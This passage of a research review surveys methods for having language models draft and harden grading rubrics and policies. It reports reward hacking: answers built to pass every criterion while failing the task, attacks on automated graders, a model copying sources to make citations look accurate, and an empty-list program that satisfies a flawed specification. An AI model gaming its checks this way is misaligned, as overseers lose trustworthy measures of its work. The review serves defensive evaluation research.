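He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with the author's intent, so they asked seven people whether the revisions had substantially changed the rules' meaning. For each revision in the table, a majority thought the meaning had not substantially changed. For the approach without training, a majority found the meaning preserved for only one rule in five. That approach turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", apparently because it had fitted the rule to its few examples. A consistency test could miss this change, because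 readers can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song.

The researchers also tried telling all five open models how to interpret the rules, without changing the rules themselves. This usually reduced disagreement, though no single instruction worked best for every rule. For a rule on equality and discrimination, the most effective instruction was to treat anything the rule doesn't list as deliberately excluded. That lowered entropy from 0.81 to 0.55, but it produces agreement by placing unlisted cases outside the rule, and edge cases are often unlisted.

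If the shop's refund policy said "refuse a refund if the tracking record shows a delivery", every reader would apply it the same way, but the shop would keep losing 20,000 dollars a year. A better test than consistency would have the policy's author decide a set of disputed cases before seeing any revision, then check which revision reproduces those decisions.

### Moderation policies that models help write

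*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a system at Cisco that leaves such decisions to people. A person identifies a wrong verdict and gives the correct one. A model then revises the policy and checks the change against the rest of the text, and the person accepts or rejects it. The system also has models from different companies apply the policy to real conversations, because models from the same company may share a bias. It traces each disagreement to an unclear passage in the policy.

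The policy on harassment grew to more than 300 lines. With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether somebody intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full policy, they disagreed in 0.4 of every 1,000.

The comparison shows that detail helps, but it doesn't show that a model is good at supplying it, because the researchers didn't test an equally long policy written by people alone. Part of the improvement comes from exclusions, such as one for fiction with no real target. When a policy excludes a class of borderline conversations, models will agree that those conversations fall outside it, whether or not the exclusion is wise.

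Models apply long policies more consistently than people do. Three people who applied the full policy on non-violent crime disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 test cases, while three models disagreed on 84. But more detail also creates new conflicts. In many of the remaining disagreements, each model cited a different clause of the same policy, such as a rule against slurs and an exception for education. Berlin and Swanda caution that disagreement between models may not be enough to find rare edge cases.

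*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a model's draft with an expert's, which the Cisco study does not do. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, a one-sentence definition of each kind of unacceptable advertisement. The model searched the web in three rounds and turned what it found into rules. The researchers then replaced one section of an expert-written advertising policy with the model's version and had GPT-4o use the policy to judge real ads.

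| Kind of ad | No section | One-sentence definition | Model's section | Expert's section | Ads tested (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 | 77 |
| Financial claims | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 | 114 |
| Exploitative | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 | 87 |
| Offensive | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 | 28 |

Averaged over the four kinds, the model's section provided about 45 per cent of the benefit of the expert's. Wu and colleagues call the score F1, but every figure matches a whole number of ads out of the totals in the last column, so it is probably the share of correct verdicts. If so, the model's section was only one ad behind the expert's on misleading and exploitative ads and three behind on offensive ones, which is too close to show which section was better. On financial claims, it was 27 ads behind, which is hard to attribute to chance.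 The researchers explain that these rules depend on the company's own compliance standards and disclaimers, which a web search is unlikely to find.

The study doesn't score borderline ads separately, but some of the rules it prints side by side show how the drafts treat them. The expert's policy bans images of well-known people who died in the last six months. The model's closest rule notes that exploitative ads may use a dead celebrity's image for financial gain. An ad for a documentary about an actor who died ten years ago passes the expert's rule, but the model's rule doesn't settle whether it is allowed. The expert also marks where violations begin for crash images, by allowing cartoons of crashes and pictures of badly damaged cars if the people in them have only minor injuries. The model's rule describes only a typical violation, images of fatal crashes.

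Some of the model's other rules are worse than vague. In a separate test on chat messages, it read a news article about the language of sex offenders and concluded that messages with sexual content often use fewer words such as "I" and "me", which can't help anyone decide whether to remove a message.

Three experienced reviewers also rated each of the model's advertising rules. For the rules on financial claims, about 74 per cent of the ratings were the top grade, meaning that the rule should appear in the company's policy. That was the highest share for any of the four kinds of ad, even though the model's section on financial claims performed furthest below the expert's. The ratings for those rules are noisy, because the reviewers agreed with each other no better than chance. Even reliable ratings would not have revealed the main problem, which was missing rules, because reviewers who grade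 a draft rule by rule have no reason to notice omissions.

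## Does it help to show the model real answers before it writes?

A wrong answer can show reviewers a missing rule that they would seldom notice by rereading the rules. A model that writes a refund rubric from the task alone has to imagine how a reply might fail. If it first reads eight replies, and one refuses a refund because the tracking record shows a delivery, it can write a criterion against that mistake. Chen and colleagues call a rubric task-grounded if it comes from the task's requirements, and behaviour-grounded if it comes from what models have done, such as past errors or the differences between two answers.

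### The same judge with and without samples

Shen, Qiu and colleagues tested both approaches in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (February 2026), using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which are now old. Each model wrote rubrics and then used them to choose between pairs of answers from two datasets, JudgeBench and PPE. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, all written by GPT-4o, on hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE has about 10,200 pairs for which users of a public chatbot site chose the answer they preferred.

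| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench, % | GPT-4o, PPE, % | Llama, JudgeBench, % | Llama, PPE, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written blind, from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written without seeing real answers made the judges 10 to 16 points less accurate than having no rubric. Letting the model read sample answers first recovered 9 to 24 points, but it beat having no rubric in only one of the four columns. Llama gained nothing from samples alone. On this evidence, samples mostly make up for the accuracy lost to a blind rubric, and the real improvement comes from the full method's later steps.

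### Why blind rubrics helped in RubricBench

In RubricBench, by contrast, every judge did at least slightly better with a rubric it had written blind. Ties may explain much of the difference. Shen and colleagues' judge marks each answer separately on each criterion, and the answer with the higher total wins. Two answers by the same model will often pass the same general criteria and so tie. If ties count as errors, a rubric that ties on 30 per cent of pairs and is right on 61 per cent of the rest scores 43 per cent. Zhang and colleagues required the judge to pick one answer, so even with a useless rubric it had a chance of being right.

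The instructions to the judge probably matter too. Shen and colleagues told it to consider only the given criterion and to ignore its own knowledge. A judge that may check only whether the reasoning is clear has to ignore a wrong final answer to a sum, which a judge without a rubric can notice. Some of RubricBench's unaided judges also did worse than chance, so there was little room for a rubric to make them worse.

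### Splitting, filtering and weighting

The full method builds a rubric in six steps:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers to the prompt. The rubric's author, also a language model, reads all eight and writes a first draft, which has 7.4 criteria on average.
2. A judge checks each criterion against the eight answers. If more than two answers meet it, the author proposes two narrower criteria.
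3. A filter discards criteria that favour answers by Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, over answers by GPT-4o.
4. Another filter removes criteria that contradict an existing one or largely repeat it. An overlap of about 70 per cent in meaning is enough.
5. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. By then, the rubric usually has about 20 criteria.
6. A formula sets the weights so that criteria that tend to give the same verdicts don't outvote the others.

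Splitting a vague criterion can make it useful. For a question about malicious prosecution, the rubric's first draft required an answer to consider "the legal elements" of the claim. The final rubric lists them: somebody started criminal proceedings, the proceedings ended in the accused's favour, there was no probable cause, and the accuser acted with malice. A grader can check an answer against this list without knowing the law.

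### Ten copies of one criterion

Shen and colleagues derive the method from a formula for how well a set of criteria can tell a better answer from a worse one. A criterion votes +1 for one answer or −1 for the other. Its edge, μ, is its average vote in the right direction, so a criterion that is right 60 per cent of the time and wrong 40 per cent has an edge of 0.2. The weights are w, and Σ is a table (the covariance matrix) of how much each criterion's errors vary and how often they coincide with the errors of the others. The method tries to maximise this quantity:

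(w·μ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw)

This quantity is the square of the weighted sum of the edges, divided by the variance of the weighted sum of the errors. The probability of a wrong verdict is at most e to the power of minus half of it, so a higher value gives a better guarantee.

If m criteria have equal weights, the same edge, the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ with each other, the formula becomes:

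m × μ² ÷ (σ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ])

The table uses an edge of 0.2 and a variance of 1. The last column assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which slightly understates the accuracy of a single criterion.

| Number of criteria | Correlation | Calculation | Quantity | Right verdicts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.04 ÷ 1 | 0.04 | 58 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.40 ÷ 1 | 0.40 | 74 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.40 ÷ 9.1 | 0.044 | 58 |

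Ten independent criteria are ten times as informative as one, but ten near-copies are barely more informative than one. Even a thousand near-copies could not raise the quantity above 0.04 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.044. A rubric that separately asks whether an answer is clear, well organised and easy to follow is longer and takes more work to apply than a rubric with just one of those criteria, but it contains almost no more information.

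Without labelled pairs, the edges are unknown, but the correlations can be estimated from unlabelled answers. The method therefore sets the weights from the correlations alone, in proportion to Σ^(−1/2) times a column of ones. This raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights in the four tests.

### Learning from a stronger model

The benefit of samples depends heavily on which models wrote them. When GPT-4o wrote the specifications using the full method, accuracy on JudgeBench was 73.3 per cent with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini, and 72.4 per cent with samples from Gemini alone. It fell to 62.3 per cent with samples from GPT-4o alone, and to 60.3 per cent with samples from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. If reading failed answers mattered most, samples from Llama, the weaker model, should have helped.

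Gemini 2.5 Pro was the stronger model, so its samples may have worked partly as an answer key. The author's instructions forbid criteria that answer the question directly, but criteria can still reveal the answer. One option in the multiple-choice legal question was that evidence of character is admissible when character is directly at issue, and the final rubric requires the answer to identify that exception.

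GPT-4o gained 6.7 points over using no rubric when it read only its own answers, and 17.7 points with Gemini's help. The strongest current models have no stronger model to help them, so they may gain less than the headline result suggests.

In a less encouraging independent test on RubricBench, showing the model sample answers gave no clear advantage over having it write the rubric blind. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, reproduced the full method in June with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. It scored 57.6 per cent, compared with 55.2 without a rubric, 59.0 with one written blind and 83.1 with the experts' rubrics. The 57.6 may be slightly too low, because their scores for each type of prompt imply an average of about 59.5, but that is also close to the blind score.

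Sun and colleagues did far better by learning from answers to other prompts. They started with 36,591 pairs of answers in which the preferred one was already marked, and had a model write criteria that told the two apart. They then trained a small neural network to choose among these criteria based on the prompt. For a new prompt, the network picks six criteria without seeing any answers. This method scored 82.8 per cent on RubricBench, almost as high as the experts' rubrics.

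The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections Zhang and colleagues used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed examples that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with the test, but the two sets may still contain similar prompts and reflect the same annotators' tastes. If the result holds elsewhere, it suggests that the important information is which answer people preferred, since eight unlabelled samples show how answers differ but not which differences matter.

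That would also explain how the RubricBench annotators wrote good rubrics without seeing the answers. They probably already knew roughly how answers go wrong and which mistakes people object to.

### Telling two excellent answers apart

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a model compare the best answers it can find. As training goes on, the rubric mostly has to rank answers that are already good. In their idealised calculation, a reward that ranked only the best 10 per cent of answers correctly gave nearly the best possible result with moderate training. A reward that got the top answers wrong eventually made the model worse.

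The method starts with a blind rubric and uses it to score a pool of answers. A model then identifies what separates the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric, and the cycle repeats.

In one example, a girl has pain near the inner corner of her eye, chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. The first draft of the rubric covers the diagnosis, the emergency and the antibiotics, but not imaging. Two answers diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer mentions this. With that and other changes, the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

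GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models. The model being trained was Qwen3-8B-Base, and its win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric used in training | Health, win rate, % | HealthBench score | Finance, win rate, % | PRBench finance score |
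|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 21.7 | 0.300 | 37.2 | 0.269 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4 | 0.291 | 39.1 | 0.269 |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5 | 0.316 | 42.2 | 0.284 |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4 | 0.335 | 48.9 | 0.296 |
| Four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4 | 0.351 | 49.6 | 0.302 |

The win rates may overstate the method's benefit, since the rubrics' author was also the judge. But scores also rose on HealthBench and PRBench, which use experts' criteria. In extended runs, models trained on the refined rubrics also improved for longer before their quality fell.

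The rubrics remained weak at the task they were designed for. Among strong answers, the blind rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference in 40.3 per cent of pairs, and the best refined version in 49.2 per cent. Ties counted as errors, so scores below 50 per cent aren't necessarily worse than guessing.

Shen and colleagues found less benefit from this kind of refinement. In their JudgeBench test with GPT-4o, *Chasing the Tail* scored 67.6 per cent, compared with 66.8 for rubrics written after one reading of the samples. They also trained Qwen3-4B with each method and tested it on HealthBench's hard questions. The model scored 58.7 per cent with *Chasing the Tail*, 59.3 with the single-reading rubrics and 61.7 with their own full method.

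A model that reads only excellent answers sees fewer mistakes to forbid, which is a drawback because model-written rubrics already have too few criteria against mistakes. Refinements that added penalties or prohibitions came somewhat more often from the good answers (56.5 per cent) than from the great ones (43.5 per cent).

### Rubrics that change during training

Samples collected before training can't show habits that the model picks up later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria as training proceeds. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt, each with one answer from the model being trained and one from an earlier version of it. o3-mini turns any difference that the rubric doesn't cover into a new criterion. Removing duplicates usually leaves about eight new criteria.

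They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. The last column corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate, % | Corrected for length, % |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Written blind by a model | 39.5 | 28.2 |
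| Written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| People's, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| People's, plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Comparing pairs of answers produced better criteria than reading answers one at a time, but most of the apparent gain came from length. New criteria from pairs added 8.6 points to the win rate with human-written rubrics, but only 2.4 points after correcting for length. On a test of graduate-level science questions, they raised accuracy from 36.2 to 38.1 per cent.

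Some of the new criteria cover faults that few writers would have thought of. One criterion, for a question about making a chemical, requires the answer not to switch languages halfway through. But the researchers' prompt had told o3-mini to watch for language switching, so people had evidently spotted the problem first. When the team grouped the new criteria by theme, about 5 per cent fell into a group covering uncertainty, edge cases and errors.

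*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train a model that searches for sources and writes research reports. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses web search results to write a permanent set of criteria for each question. During training, it reads several of the model's answers and adds criteria that reward newly found strengths or penalise bad habits. One such habit was copying passages word for word from sources to make the citations look more accurate.

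The gains were modest. In an early test without evolving criteria, the model averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks before this training. Training raised the average to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with blind rubrics written for each question, and 56.7 with rubrics written after a search. On HealthBench, the blind rubrics lowered the score from 37.5 to 34.8. In a longer run, leaving out the evolving criteria lowered scores by up to 2 points.

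### Failures too rare for the sample

Eight answers will usually show a common failure and miss a rare one. If each answer has the same independent chance of containing the failure, these are the odds:

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that eight answers include it, % |
|---|---|
| 1 answer in 4 | 90 |
| 1 in 20 | 34 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 |
| 1 in 500 | 1.6 |

Whoever writes the specification would have to read about 1,500 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 500. Rezaei and colleagues also tell the model, "Do not use your own knowledge to introduce new criteria". This instruction stops the model from inventing boilerplate, but also from adding a danger it knows about that does not appear in the sample.

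Several methods would undervalue a rare failure even if it appeared. In one baseline, *SibylSense* (2026) prompts the model for criteria that catch recurring mistakes. *DR Tulu* deletes an evolving criterion if every sampled answer gets the same score on it, so a criterion against a rare mistake will usually be deleted before the mistake comes up again. Permanent criteria aren't deleted this way, so an author who foresees a rare failure could make its criterion permanent.

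The formula that Shen and colleagues maximise has the same bias. Suppose a criterion catches a mistake made in 1 answer in 500 and is never wrong. It separates only about 1 pair of answers in 250, so its edge and variance are both about 0.004, and it scores 0.004² ÷ 0.004 = 0.004. A criterion that is wrong 40 per cent of the time scores about ten times as much. The formula doesn't account for how serious the mistake is.

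*Chasing the Tail* does weight criteria by importance, from 1 to 3. Its prompt assigns a weight of 1 when "an extreme edge case would be missed" but overall quality wouldn't suffer. That is reasonable for a trivial case, but it may encourage the model to treat unusual cases as unimportant. Even the most important criterion counts only three times as much as the least important.

Sun and colleagues' bank of learned criteria, which captures common failures, nearly matched the experts' rubrics on RubricBench overall. On safety prompts, however, it scored 83.8 per cent, compared with 92.5 for the experts' rubrics. The researchers attribute the difference to rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when to refuse. The gap amounts to only seven pairs, because RubricBench has few safety prompts.

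A rare situation is easier to deal with than a rare failure. A random sample of replies will seldom include one about a missing parcel, but if someone writes a prompt about that case, several of the model's eight replies may well refuse the refund. Samples can therefore help with edge cases, but someone still has to think of the unusual prompts.

This works less well if all eight replies make the same mistake, because comparing them then shows no difference. A prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) could make this worse, because it treats content that two answers share as probably essential and gives it the highest importance. If both replies relied on the tracking record, the rubric might require replies to do so. Shen and colleagues instead treat shared content as a sign that a criterion is too broad. If six of eight replies opened a search with the carrier, their method would look for narrower criteria,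 even though the customer needs that search. Both approaches use frequency as a clue to importance, although it is a poor guide.

### Criteria fitted to the samples

A sample can also lead the model to add criteria that have little to do with quality. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a sales email that is "as short as possible" and focuses on how much money the service will make the customer. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final one has 30, and it replaces the word limit with a vague criterion about concise language. It also rewards an analogy, a case study, statistics, a free audit and a description of the technical process, among other things, so an email that met all 30 criteria would be long.

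Another prompt is a question about how many apples are left if there are 10 today and 1 was eaten yesterday. The final rubric keeps the sensible criteria from the first draft but adds two that reward storytelling, perhaps because one of the sample answers included a story. The method looks for differences between answers, and once they all give the right number, they differ almost only in style.

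Shen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on the duplicate filter and the stopping rule to limit it, but neither checks whether a criterion matters. The filter that compares a strong model with a weak one comes closer to checking this, but they warn that it can fail when people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal. If the weaker model refuses a dangerous request and the stronger one complies, the filter will discard the criterion that requires a refusal. They recommend turning the filter off or adjusting it for such subjects.

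*CDRRM* (2026) keeps a rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer from the pair that inspired the rubric. This removes rubrics that favor the worse answer, but it can't detect a rubric that works only on that pair. If the better of two refund replies happens to use the customer's first name, a rubric that rewards first names will pass. A fairer check would use pairs that the rubric's author has never seen, including some in which the reply with the first name refuses the refund.

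## Can a model find the gaps by attacking its own draft?

A sample of eight answers will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 500. A model can instead try to write an answer that satisfies every clause of the draft but is plainly wrong, then change the draft so that this answer fails.

Models sometimes find such answers without being asked. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a formal specification for a program that should sort a list of numbers and remove duplicates. It says that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and appears once in the result. A model satisfied this with a program that always returns an empty list. Both halves of the condition are then false for every number, so the condition holds. The clause looks sensible until someone tries the empty list, which also suggests the repair of requiring every number in the input to appear in the result.

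### How RubricArmor works

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe an automatic version of this search. Their system, RubricArmor, dates from October. A language model first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and each round then has up to six steps:

1. The attacker reads the prompt, the rubric and a record of earlier attempts. It writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the failure.
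2. The grader checks the answer against each criterion separately.
3. The quality judge sees the prompt, the answer and the alleged failure, but not the rubric or the scores. It decides whether the failure is really there and whether it seriously harms the answer.
4. The repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this failure and similar ones.
5. The grader marks the same answer with the revised rubric.
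6. The reviewer checks that the change is justified, that the other valid criteria are intact and that good answers can still pass.

An attack succeeds only if the answer gets full marks and the quality judge confirms a serious failure. The system accepts a repair only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and the reviewer approves the change. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row that leave the rubric unchanged. For more than half of the prompts, it stops for the second reason. The total cost flattens after round three, so many of those rubrics probably never change.

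In the paper's simplest example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

### One round on the refund policy

The same steps work on a policy, with decisions in place of answers. Suppose the shop's draft has four rules:

1. Refund goods that customers return within 30 days.
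2. Pass refunds above 500 dollars to a manager.
3. If a customer reports that a parcel marked as delivered never arrived, open a search with the carrier.
4. Send the customer a written decision with a reason.

The attacker proposes a case in which a customer reports that an 80-dollar kettle never arrived. The shop opens a search, and the carrier replies that the driver left the parcel in the wrong street. The shop then writes to the customer, refusing a refund because the customer hasn't returned the kettle.

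This decision breaks none of the four rules. But the quality judge, who hasn't seen the rules, confirms that it is wrong, since the customer paid for a kettle that the shop knows went elsewhere. The draft requires a search but includes no instructions for using the result.

The smallest repair adds to rule 3: "Refund the customer if the search shows that the parcel went to the wrong address." A broader repair would be to refund everyone who reports a missing parcel. Both catch the bad decision, so the shop tries them on cases where it already knows the right outcome:

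| Case | Right decision | Under the broad repair | Under the smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver left the parcel in the wrong street | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| The carrier has the customer's own signature for the parcel | Refuse | Refund | Shop can refuse |
| The customer returns goods on day 12 | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| The customer returns goods on day 45 | Refuse | Shop can refuse | Shop can refuse |

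The shop rejects the broad repair because it would have to pay customers who signed for their parcels. The smallest repair gets all four cases right but leaves a gap that the next attack could find. The shop can still refuse to pay if the carrier can't find out where the parcel went. A third attack could show that the carrier's search might never end, leaving the customer waiting.

### Results

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. In each pair, one answer was already marked as better. A tie counted as half right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, wrote the rubrics in the table, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers. *Chasing the Tail* was the strongest competing method. It revises a rubric by comparing the best answers it can find.

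| Test set | Rubric from the prompt alone, % | *Chasing the Tail*, % | RubricArmor, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.0 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 53.7 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 70.6 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 69.2 | 67.1 | 72.6 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 64.4 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 77.6 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| RM-Bench, coding | 69.0 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
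| RM-Bench, safety | 89.9 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 74.7 | 72.4 | 78.7 |
| Average | 70.11 | 73.97 | 77.09 |

This gain is much larger than in RubricBench, where extra rounds of plain revision changed accuracy by about a point at most. The biggest improvements over the first draft, 12 to 13 points, are on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, which have a right answer. The repairer has to write the facts and values a grader needs into the criteria, so part of the gain may come from extra attempts at solving the problem. On safety, where unusual cases matter most, the gain is only 1.7 points.

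Which model writes the draft can matter more than the attacks. On JudgeBench as a whole, RubricArmor raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 62.1 to 73.6 per cent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 scored 83.5 and 85.4 per cent with their first drafts. The attacks added 4.0 points for DeepSeek and 0.9 for GLM. On the difficult chat prompts, they added 5 to 6 points for both, so stronger models can still benefit. RubricArmor's advantage over first drafts also held with five other graders, which suggests the repairs don't only help when GPT-4.1 mini is the grader.

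The team then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. *Chasing the Tail* narrowly won the other two, both on measures that don't correct for length or style. On HealthBench's hardest questions, RubricArmor had the highest average for all three models, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, although other methods scored higher on accuracy alone for two of the models. Yang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A direct test would have a new attacker try to exploit the finished rubrics.

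### Why write the bad answer out?

To find out what helps, Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Version | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| First draft, with no attacks | 70.11 |
| The attacker describes possible failures but writes no answer | 71.69 |
| The attacker writes an answer that satisfies the rubric, without trying to make it bad | 72.80 |
| Full method | 77.09 |

The method in the second row is close to asking the model what is missing. It improves the average by 1.6 points but lowers accuracy on difficult chat prompts from 74.7 to 69.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that repairs for unconfirmed failures can penalise good answers. The method in the third row improves the average by 2.7 points, and the full method improves it by 7.0, more than the other two gains combined.

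These comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing the answer. The second version also loses the grader and the quality judge, because both need an answer to check. The third version also skips the quality judge. A written answer may help mainly because another model can check it.

Nobody seems to have replicated RubricArmor yet. The closest thing to an independent test is one step in *Rubricon*, also from October. Before that step, the system borrows missing criteria from spare drafts and checks the rubric against the prompt for others. These two earlier steps added four criteria on average, but the rank correlation with experts' rubrics stayed at 0.36. The model then wrote deliberately weak answers, and a reviewer that had not seen the rubric listed their defects. This added 3.7 criteria and raised the correlation to 0.39. The gain is small, and one of the four benchmarks has only 28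 tasks but counts for a quarter of the average.

*SibylSense*, from February, trains its attacker instead of prompting it. This raised the trained model's win rate from 56.0 to 60.6 per cent on medical questions, but only from 52.6 to 52.9 on summaries of government reports. In one medical case, a stroke patient's first symptoms had begun five hours earlier, just past the usual limit of about four and a half hours for a clot-dissolving drug. The attacker's answer was detailed and plausible but didn't clearly explain why removing the clot mechanically was the better choice. The system then added a criterion requiring answers to compare the treatments.

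Concrete failures also help models repair other kinds of work. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested ways of telling a model that its answer violated a requirement. The model's repairs succeeded 18.5 percentage points more often when the feedback included a specific situation in which the answer failed than when the feedback only named the requirement. The model was correcting its answers, not the requirements, but a model repairing a draft specification may also benefit from seeing where the draft fails.

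### When the attacker and the judge think alike

In RubricArmor, one model plays every role except the grader's. If that model wrongly treats a tracking record as proof of delivery, the attacker is unlikely to offer a refusal based on that record as an example of a bad decision, and the quality judge is unlikely to confirm that it is one. The gap can therefore remain after all seven rounds.

Qin and colleagues tested how much each role matters, using 45 hard tasks with no honest definite answer and rubrics written by Claude Opus 5. When Opus 5 attacked the rubrics, it found 16 that rewarded a dishonest answer at least as highly as an honest one. GPT-5.5 found 15. Together they found 19, so adding GPT-5.5 as a second attacker exposed only three more than Opus 5 found alone.

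Changing the model that confirmed the dishonesty made a much bigger difference. Opus 5 confirmed 15 exploits from the same GPT-5.5 answers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed 34. A team that can add only one outside model may therefore do best to use it as the quality judge. But the study can't show which of the three was right, and a judge that reports nonexistent failures will cause needless repairs.

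In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) used models from three companies to attack, score and verify. Their rubrics, from May, are designed for use across many prompts. Repairs reduced the share of successful attacks from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent, but when people checked the exploits the verifier reported, only 72.7 per cent were real.

Repairs can still hold up against other companies' models. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, applied the idea to programs that automatically grade computer tasks. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna did the attacking and repairing on 102 tasks. Three stronger models then attacked the results with the grader's code in view:

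| Attacker | Successful attacks before, % | Successful attacks after, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 40 |

The defences worked against all three but left many holes. These results may not fully carry over to written rubrics, which leave more to interpretation than a program that runs tests.

### Repairs that go too far

If a system looks only for bad answers that pass, it can keep making the draft stricter until good answers fail. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) guard against this with a third model that tries to solve the task honestly after each repair. When they instead checked only that one known solution still passed, they missed a repair that blocked a legitimate technique the solution didn't use.

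Zeng and colleagues use three checks: a reviewer reads the change, the system regrades known good solutions, and a model attempts the task from scratch. The next table shows results with Claude Opus 5 on the same 102 tasks, after the researchers isolated the grader from the model's workspace.

| Repair | Honest attempts that pass, % | Attacks that succeed, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 96.1 |
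| One repair based on up to 15 attacks, without checks | 83.0 | 72.5 |
| One repair based on up to 15 attacks, with checks | 93.8 | 83.3 |
| Repeated attacks and repairs, with checks | 91.2 | 63.1 |

Without the checks, the single repair cost about 11 points in honest passes. Repeated rounds stopped the most attacks at a much smaller cost.

RubricArmor has a reviewer but neither of the other two checks. The reviewer judges whether good answers could still pass, but the grader never scores a good answer against the revised rubric. The four refund cases are therefore a stricter test than the one RubricArmor uses.

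These attacks also miss criteria that were too strict from the start. The letter-case specification in *Spec-Harness* needs to be tightened because it accepts wrong outputs and loosened because it excludes valid inputs. An attacker can reveal the first fault with a bad answer that passes, but finding the second would require a good answer that the draft rejects. Such an answer would have exposed the expert's overly strict criterion in RubricBench's savings example.

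Repairs can make a rubric longer, too. RubricArmor's rubrics grew only from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on JudgeBench, although the count doesn't measure how much longer each criterion became. The rubrics in *Rubricon* grew to an average of 31.0 criteria before pruning cut them to 26.7. Roy and colleagues limit each revised criterion to 150 words and two anti-gaming clauses.

Extra detail in a rubric can even help an attacker. On Qin and colleagues' hard tasks, attackers exploited rubrics from seven of eleven models at least as often as a generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn what to make up from a criterion such as "state the threshold".

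### Likely failures and costly ones

Preference accuracy is a poor measure of whether these repairs work. Roy and colleagues' repairs cut successful attacks by more than a fifth, but preference accuracy barely changed, from 65.0 to 64.9 per cent. Ordinary pairs of answers may seldom contain the exploits that the repairs prevent. RubricArmor could have gained its seven points mostly by catching common mistakes, so we can't tell from its nine test sets how many rare, serious failures it would prevent.

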